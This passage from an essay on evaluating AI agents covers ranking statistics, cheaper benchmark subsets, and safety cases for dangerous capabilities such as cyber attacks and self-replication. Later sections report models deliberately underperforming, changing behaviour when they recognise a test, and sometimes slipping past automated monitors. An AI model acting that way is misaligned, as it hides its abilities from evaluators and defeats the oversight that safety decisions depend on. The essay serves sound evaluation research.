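The share of pairs in the same order, *C*/(*C* + *D*), is therefore (1 + τ)/2. A tau of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings. The 84% of pairs that PACE ordered correctly would correspond to a tau of 0.68. This conversion does not hold when there are ties, because a tied pair is in neither the same order nor the opposite order. The common variant tau-b changes the denominator to account for ties.

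The two measures respond differently to the same number of mistakes. Here are six agents and two ways their small two-day migrations might turn out:

| Agent | A | B | C | D | E | F | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on short tests | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | | |
| Position on migrations, first case | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Position on migrations, second case | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

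Two of the 15 pairs are reversed in each case, so tau is the same. Rho is lower in the second case because A drops two places, and rho squares the rank differences, which gives large moves more weight.

With only six agents, the two rankings can agree closely by chance. If the rankings were unrelated, at least 13 of the 15 pairs of agents would be in the same order in both about 3% of the time. With four agents, unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in 24.

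Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the list, which matters most to a company that will choose one agent. The measures also don't reflect how much worse a wrongly chosen agent performs. If A completes 69% of the small migrations and B 70%, ranking A above B hardly matters. The company should therefore also report the difference in success rate between the agent that the short tests would have chosen and the one that did best.

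### Ranking with fewer tests

Running agents on a full benchmark is expensive. One run on GAIA's 165 tasks cost a median of $140 and as much as $2,829 in the data from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026). Ndzomga collected the data to see whether part of a benchmark would rank agents the same way as the full benchmark. The data cover eight agent benchmarks, with 13 to 101 agents on each and 33 scaffolds in all.

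Ndzomga's rule keeps only tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70% among earlier agents. It comes from item response theory, which models the chance of passing a test item as a function of ability. In a simple version of the theory, the information an item gives about ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of passing. This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and less than 0.05 at 5%. A task that all agents pass or all fail can't affect their ranking.

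To test the rule, Ndzomga selected tasks using the results of some agents and checked how well those tasks ranked the agents left out. On the seven benchmarks with enough mid-range tasks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.95 with one agent left out at a time and 0.93 with whole scaffolds left out.

Predictions of the scores themselves were much less reliable. Averaged over several ways of selecting tasks, they explained 74% of the variation in full scores when single agents were left out, but 50% when scaffolds were left out. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, predictions for new scaffolds were worse than guessing the average score for every agent, even though the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

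A subset of tests can preserve the order of the agents but distort their scores. For example, of the company's 20 tests, all agents pass 8 and all fail 4. Of the remaining 8, which are the informative ones, agent A passes 6 and agent B passes 2. A scores 70% and B scores 50% on the full set, but they score 75% and 25% on the informative tests. A still leads, but its lead grows from 20 percentage points to 50.

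The rule was not always much better than choosing tasks at random. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 101 agents, both methods had an average rank correlation of 0.98. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the rule reached 0.90 and random selection 0.78. Much of the benefit came from dropping the hardest tasks, since selecting only the hardest tasks gave a correlation of 0.64 across the benchmarks. The rule also needs past results for about five to ten agents, and a jump in agents' ability can make the selected tasks too easy.

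These correlations are high partly because the full score includes the selected tasks' recorded results. In τ-bench's airline section, the rule kept 28 of 50 tasks, and scores on those tasks correlated with the full scores at about 0.95. Even if every result were pure luck, a random 28 tasks would correlate with the total over all 50 at about √(28/50), or 0.75. Comparing the selected tasks with tasks outside the selection would be a fairer test of whether the ranking reflects ability.

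Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, adapted the rule for a different purpose, estimating each agent's success rate on a full benchmark. When they used 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the median error was 12.6 percentage points for the tasks with pass rates nearest 50%, 3.3 for a random selection, and 1.8 for a selection spread over categories such as repository and length. The adapted rule did worse than random selection on eight of their ten benchmarks.

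They also looked for tasks that would expose an agent's failures. Tasks that a language model had judged difficult revealed a median of 53 failures in 100, about twice as many as random tasks. A company therefore has to decide whether it wants to rank agents or find their failures before it shortens its tests. If every agent fails the test of deciding whether to roll back, that test can't help rank them, but the result may be the most important warning the company gets.

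Ndzomga's subsets of tasks reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of agents, and Asgari and colleagues' subsets reproduce the full benchmark's scores. Neither study compares subset results with results on longer work. If the full benchmark ranks agents wrongly for the billing migration, a subset that perfectly reproduces its ranking will also rank them wrongly.

### Whether the order carries over

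Ndzomga defends rankings partly by arguing that a benchmark's biases distort scores more than rankings, since stretching or shifting all scores equally leaves their order unchanged. This argument holds only for biases that affect all agents alike. The scoring flaw in τ-bench affected agents differently, putting one that did nothing ahead of one built on GPT-4o.

Agents' rankings can also change when the tasks change. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) compares rankings on the public leaderboard and in a hidden evaluation for a competition in which 149 teams entered agents for industrial maintenance. The rank correlation was 0.69 among 20 teams in the planning track. It was −0.13 among 13 teams in the execution track, where the public ranking did not predict the hidden one.

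The second figure is weak evidence, because its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues treat it as only suggestive. The planning result is firmer, but the 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so many tied. Their average score fell by 11.3 points in the hidden evaluation, possibly because teams had tuned their agents to the public tasks. These results all come from one competition, so they don't show whether a ranking changes when tasks get longer.

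Patel and colleagues call the correlation between the order on a benchmark and the order on new tasks its predictive validity, and they want leaderboards to rank by it instead of by average score. A correlation of this kind describes a whole leaderboard, though, so it can't rank the individual agents. For that they suggest a score of the form

PV = α × average − β × rank instability − γ × spread

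Rank instability is how much an agent's position varies between different sets of new tasks, and spread is the interquartile range of its scores on individual tasks (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). The formula is untested, and its weights α, β and γ have not been chosen. With pass-or-fail tests, the spread term could make an agent lose points by improving, because the interquartile range is 0 for an agent that passes 20% of them and 1 for an agent that passes 50%.

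The checks they propose for leaderboards are more useful to the billing company, because they need only short tests:

- Rank the agents on some of the tests and see whether the order holds on others of the same kinds.
- Rank them without one kind of work, such as reconciliation, and see whether the order holds for that work.
- Repeat the tests with reworded requests, renamed tables or irrelevant details added.

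Patel and colleagues consider passing the first check uninformative, but they treat a failure as strong evidence against the ranking. If renaming the tables changes the ranking, it is a poor basis for choosing an agent to work for four weeks. A ranking that passes all three checks could still change on the migration, because a slower agent may overtake a faster one when it has more time, and an agent that makes more mistakes may overtake others by repairing them.

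The scaffold can also change the order. Ndzomga's results for new scaffolds show that tasks selected with one group of scaffolds can rank agents in another, but not that models keep their order when they move between scaffolds. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the scaffold ZeroClaw raised Gemma's scores but lowered Qwen's. Patel and colleagues also describe an experiment on software for electrical transformers in which changes to how the agent planned and checked its work raised the pass rate from 43.2% to 55.5%, a gain about three times A's four-point lead over B.

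A single total also depends on how much weight each kind of test gets. Suppose A passes 90% of the script tests and 50% of the reconciliation tests, while B passes 70% and 68%. With equal weights, A leads 70% to 69%. If reconciliation gets 60% of the weight, B leads 68.8% to 66%. The order stays the same under every weighting only when one agent leads on every kind of test.

### Reporting a ranking

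Someone who reads a ranking needs enough information to judge whether it applies to their own choice. The company could prepare its report as follows:

1. Name each agent in full, with the model version, scaffold, tools and reasoning setting. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) criticises coding benchmarks for merging the model, the scaffold and the environment into one score. Only a comparison in which everything but the model stays the same supports a claim about models.
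2. State the budget, the number of runs per test and the treatment of unfinished runs.
3. Give the scores and the paired differences with their intervals. A list of positions hides whether first and second place are one point apart or twenty.
4. Mark as tied the agents that the tests can't separate.
5. State how many agents took part, including any that the report leaves out, and base the leader's margin on tests that played no part in selecting it.
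6. Give the weights for the different kinds of tests and say whether other reasonable weights would change the order.
7. Describe the evidence that the order carries over, including the longest task on which anyone checked it, the number of agents, rho or tau, and the success rate lost by following the short tests.

The company would report that A passed 62 of 100 one-hour tests and B passed 58, with the same scaffold and time limit, and that the interval for the difference runs from −4 to 12 points. It would list the two agents as tied. If it had also run six agents on small migrations and got the results in the table above, it would add that the tests ordered 13 of 15 pairs correctly on two-day tasks, and that it had not checked the order on longer ones.

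## Judging whether an agent could do a task that must not be run

The billing company can eventually check its forecast against how the migration goes. That isn't possible for tasks too dangerous to run even once, such as attacking a real company's network or having an agent copy itself to outside computers and keep the copies running. Forecasts for these tasks have to rely on tests of separate skills and, at best, a simulation of the whole task.

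### What a failure or a pass can show

An agent's chance of completing a dangerous task in a single attempt can't exceed its success rate on the weakest skill the task requires, as long as the test of that skill is no harder than the real thing. For example, if every way of doing the task requires the same five skills and the agent succeeds at one of them in only 2% of attempts, its chance of completing the task is at most 2%, however good it is at the other four.

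Reliable failure at a required skill is evidence that an agent cannot do the task, but passing a test of every listed skill doesn't establish that it can. As with the billing migration, an agent that succeeds at each of the five skills 90% of the time may still be unable to combine them or recover from a mistake, and the list may leave out a skill the task requires.

Showing that an agent reliably fails a task takes many attempts. An agent that fails a test ten times out of ten could still have a success rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A low success rate may also be enough for an agent that can keep trying. At 2% per attempt, 50 independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, so an agent with a 2% rate can be judged unable to do the task only if a failed attempt would raise the alarm or otherwise prevent it from trying again.

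### Inability arguments

Engineers in dangerous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For AI, the simplest kind is the inability argument. As *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it, the developer claims that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries, breaks that claim into several capability limits, and gives evidence that the system stays within each one.

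Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for cyber attacks. It has four steps:

1. Describe the ways in which harm could happen, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person without security expertise who uses the AI system to find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
2. Choose proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for the harmful work.
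3. Set a threshold score for each proxy task, ideally by measuring how people at different levels of expertise do on it.
4. Show that the system scores below the threshold, and that the testers tried hard enough to get a good score out of it.

They also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. One is that testers may have a commercial incentive to choose tasks the system does badly.

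To show that an agent can't do a harmful task by testing it on a proxy, we must assume that any system that fails the proxy would also fail the harmful task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, call this assumption proxy-task validity. Goemans and colleagues first define a proxy task more loosely, as one on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability. Correlation isn't enough to show inability, because scores on security exercises could correlate at 0.9 with skill at real attacks across many agents, and one agent could still fail the exercises and carry out an attack. Goemans and colleagues later require the stronger link, counting proxy tasks as adequate only if a score below the threshold implies that the risk is of no concern.

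### Routes that nobody listed

The weak premise in an inability argument is that every route to the task requires the tested skill. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps defend this premise when the concern is people misusing the AI, if the testers understand the possible methods as well as the attackers do. They see no way to defend it for an AI system acting by itself, because it may use methods no person would think of.

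Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest routes to harm, reasoning that a system that can't manage those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This assumes that people and agents find the same things easy. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, notes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily completes others that people find hard.

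A test in late 2026 showed how hard it is to list the routes in advance. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

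The agents received a goal and no suggested method. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a configuration error in the network let them reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outer machines. A tester who had listed taking over an outer machine as a required skill would have been wrong, and an agent that failed a test of that skill might still have reached the goal. The error makes the result less impressive as hacking, but real networks contain configuration errors too.

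Goemans and colleagues want the developer to watch for new kinds of attack after release rather than rely on tests to cover them. They also want the developer to revise the safety case when such an attack appears and have a way to take the system offline quickly. They concede that the harm could come faster than anyone can respond, and that a developer can't effectively take a model offline once people have downloaded copies of it.

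### Elicitation, margins and retesting

Elicitation means getting an agent to perform as well as it can. If testers do it poorly, the agent may fail a test only because they put in too little effort. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, two weeks of work on the scaffold raised one model's success on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The institute's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

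How hard testers must work to elicit a system's abilities depends on whose use of the system the claim covers. For a novice attacker, Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation. For a sophisticated one, they want testers to add tools, improve the scaffold and fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of success) until more work brings little gain. Even then, a hostile state may have better training examples than the testers. For a system acting autonomously, Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers would need to get close to the true limit of its ability, and that nobody knows how to confirm that they have.

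A safety margin allows for some of this. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting thresholds low enough that an improvement after the test doesn't immediately make the system dangerous. Suppose a pass rate of 60% on a set of tests would be alarming, a better scaffold could add 10 points, and new models gain 2 points a month. A developer who tests every six months should then act at a pass rate of 38% (60 − 10 − 12).

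The margin is only as reliable as the estimate of growth, and progress can come in jumps. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one solved a simulated network that the older one had failed to solve. Developers therefore need to test new versions of a model as well as new models.

Some safety plans rely on precursors, abilities that should appear before a dangerous ability and so warn of it. Barnett and Thiergart object that the two might arrive together, or that the dangerous ability might not require the precursor. Apollo Research's tests for components of scheming predicted later results poorly, which is a reason to take this objection seriously.

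### Single skills and a 32-step attack

Component tests and longer simulations are easiest to compare in cyber security, because AISI runs both. Each of its narrow tasks tests one kind of skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. In its simulation "The Last Ones", an agent must complete 32 steps to take over a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps as grouped into nine milestones.

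In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the first version of that model succeeded at 73% of expert-level narrow tasks and finished the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, completing 22 steps on average. If each of the nine milestones had been as hard as an expert-level task, it would have finished about 6% of the time (0.73⁹). It may have done better because the simulation's steps are easier than those tasks or because it recovered from failures. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its completion rate on the simulation is also wide, from 7% to 65%.

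The newer models reversed the pattern. AISI's six longest narrow tasks would each take an expert at least eight hours. The later version of Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. In the simulation, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. A 30% success rate corresponds to about 87% per milestone, so a model with near-perfect scores on single skills can still fail most runs of the whole attack. The narrow tasks had also reached their ceiling, as METR's have, so they could hardly distinguish the two models.

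Component tests can also rank agents wrongly. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but got less far in the simulation than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI can't tell whether a model that stalls in the simulation lacks a particular skill or can't sustain a long piece of work, and it regards the simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few.

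A larger contrast comes from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On single-skill challenges in two categories, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and 85%, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in both. On Zero Energy, Sol always failed and Astra always succeeded. Different organisations ran these tests under different conditions, so the comparison is rough. But anyone who saw only the single-skill scores would have thought the models were close in ability.

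Even when an agent completes a simulation, the result supports only a limited claim. The simulation "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

### Skills needed for replication

Public benchmarks don't help judge whether an agent could copy itself and keep running. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about self-replication or evading human oversight. AISI built its own set of 20 tests, RepliBench, which covers skills such as obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it and keeping access to it.

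On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. The institute still judged that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. They did best at simplified versions of the early stages and struggled with the later stages. In a real attempt, they would have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing.

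An agent can average 60% across the stages of a task and still be very unlikely to complete the whole sequence, so AISI's judgement doesn't contradict its scores. In an invented example with four stages at 90%, 85%, 45% and 20%, the average is 60%, but the product is about 7%. If every route requires the last stage, the chance of completing the sequence in a single attempt can't exceed 20%. The last stage is also the place to look for a change, because a rise from 20% to 80% there would quadruple the product but raise the average by only 15 points.

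The judgement rests on models from 2025 or earlier, so it isn't evidence about the models of late 2026.

### How far a result should move the estimate

We can quantify the asymmetry with Bayes' rule. Suppose that, before testing, an agent has a 20% chance of being capable of the dangerous task. Suppose also that 95% of capable agents pass a battery of skill tests, as do 30% of incapable agents, because they have the separate skills but can't combine them.

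Of 1,000 such agents, 200 are capable, and 10 of those fail. Of the 800 incapable agents, 560 fail. A fail therefore almost rules out that an agent is capable, since the chance is only 10/570, or about 2%. The other 190 capable agents and 240 incapable agents pass, so a pass raises the chance from 20% to 190/430, or about 44%, which still leaves the agent slightly more likely to be incapable than capable.

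Failing the test is much weaker evidence that an agent can't do the task if capable agents often fail too. A capable agent might fail because the testers elicited its skills poorly, because it deliberately underperformed, or because it would do the task in a way that doesn't need the tested skills.

| Capable agents that pass | Chance of capability after a fail | Chance of capability after a pass |
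|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 44% |
| 70% | 10% | 37% |
| 50% | 15% | 29% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, capable agents pass no more often than incapable ones, so the result carries no information.

Repeating the battery helps only if the causes of failure vary from one test to the next. At a pass rate of 70%, a second, independent failure would lower the chance that the agent can do the task from 10% to about 4%. If the cause of the first failure is present in every test, the chance stays at 10%. A test by new testers with a different scaffold is therefore more useful than another run of the same test.

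The hardest figure to obtain is the pass rate of capable agents on the battery. If testers could run the task, they could see which agents succeed and check how those agents did on the battery. Because they can't run it, nobody knows which agents are capable, and the 95% has to come from expert judgement or from a simulation that may differ from the real task.

### Agents that recognise a test

To deliberately underperform, or sandbag, an agent must know or suspect that it is being tested. AISI cites research showing that models can sometimes tell tests from real use. When told to underperform, models can do badly on dangerous tasks and normally on harmless ones, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. AISI's own tests confirmed that models several generations old can do this.

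AISI checked whether models underperform on purpose without being told to. It used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past test runs and found no case in which a model wrote that it intended to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently.

Finding no instances in 2,700 runs would put the rate below about 0.1% if the monitor had caught every instance, but the monitor could find only intentions that the models wrote down. AISI also found that both its monitors and its probes of a model's internal activity became less accurate on a harder task with a larger model, partly because monitors struggle to distinguish sandbagging from honest mistakes. A low rate among past models is also weak evidence about a future model that has more reason or ability to hide a skill.

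An agent that recognises a simulation might score too high because it takes risks it would avoid on a real network. Sandbagging, though, only makes scores too low. It weakens the evidence from a fail but not from a pass, because an agent can't fake a skill it lacks unless the scoring is faulty.

One way to check whether a model is hiding a skill is to fine-tune it on examples of success, which Goemans and colleagues argue should bring the skill out. They add that this could fail if the examples are poor or if the model uses a method the testers haven't thought of. In 2024 they considered it very unlikely that models of the time could deceive testers in this way, but that offers little reassurance about current models.

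### How developers use the results

Barnett and Thiergart described the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2024. Under all three, if a model could do certain proxy tasks, the developer would take some action, such as holding back the release until it had dealt with the risk. The unstated assumption was that a model that couldn't do the tasks was safe to release.

A developer needs different evidence to add safeguards after a model passes proxy tasks than to release the model after it fails them. Adding safeguards may be a response to a false alarm, but it doesn't require any assumption about other ways the model could do the real task. To release the model after a fail, the developer has to assume that the proxy tasks are valid, that the testers elicited the model's abilities well, and that the model wasn't sandbagging.

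OpenAI's current framework defines its highest cyber threshold, Critical, by what a model could do to real targets. A model meets it if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The template by Goemans and colleagues uses thresholds that a tester can compare directly with test results, such as the score of a person with a little professional experience. OpenAI's wording is closer to the harm that people care about, but testers have to infer more to judge from test results whether a model meets the threshold.

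That inference is even harder because "hardened", the word OpenAI uses for such targets, has no agreed meaning. AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network, and GPT-6 Astra solved it. Irregular found that the same model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true if the targets differed.

In August 2026, before it had finished testing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. Under this approach, a developer acts when it can't show that a model is below the threshold, without waiting for proof that the model is above it. OpenAI later combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments, and in September it classed Astra as Critical.

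### Precaution and the complaint of overstatement

Critics of such tests can point to the testers' own caveats. The UK government says AISI's trends report shows what systems can do in controlled tests and doesn't assess real-world risks today. In Zero Energy, the models ran without their usual safeguards, no security team was watching, and one standard protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A developer that treats every pass as a real danger will withhold useful systems for no benefit. In the worked example, more than half of the agents that pass are incapable.

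But the tests also leave out things that would help an agent. AISI caps its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. In its simulations, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI calls the Zero Energy results a minimum, and the National Cyber Security Centre noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Nobody has measured the relative sizes of these influences, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

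When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends, as with the billing migration, on how bad each kind of mistake would be. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that the evidence an assessor requires should also depend on who would suffer from an error and what the alternatives are. Suppose that releasing a capable agent without extra safeguards would cause $1 billion of harm, and that safeguards costing $30 million would prevent all of it. The safeguards are worth buying if the chance that the agent is capable is above 3%. After a fail on the well-run battery, that chance is about 2%, so the developer could do without them. If only 70% of capable agents pass the battery, the chance after a fail is about 10%, and the developer should pay for them.

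Barnett and Thiergart go further, proposing that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests for outside experts to review, and that regulators be able to stop the development of high-risk systems when those assumptions are not very likely to hold. They also argue that several of these assumptions can't currently be justified for autonomous systems, so a strict version of this rule could stop such development regardless of the test results. Goemans and colleagues are more willing to work with imperfect safety cases, because writing the argument out shows people exactly where they disagree. Their approach suits a system that its developer can monitor and withdraw, but it is much riskier for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take the model back if it discovers a missed route after release.
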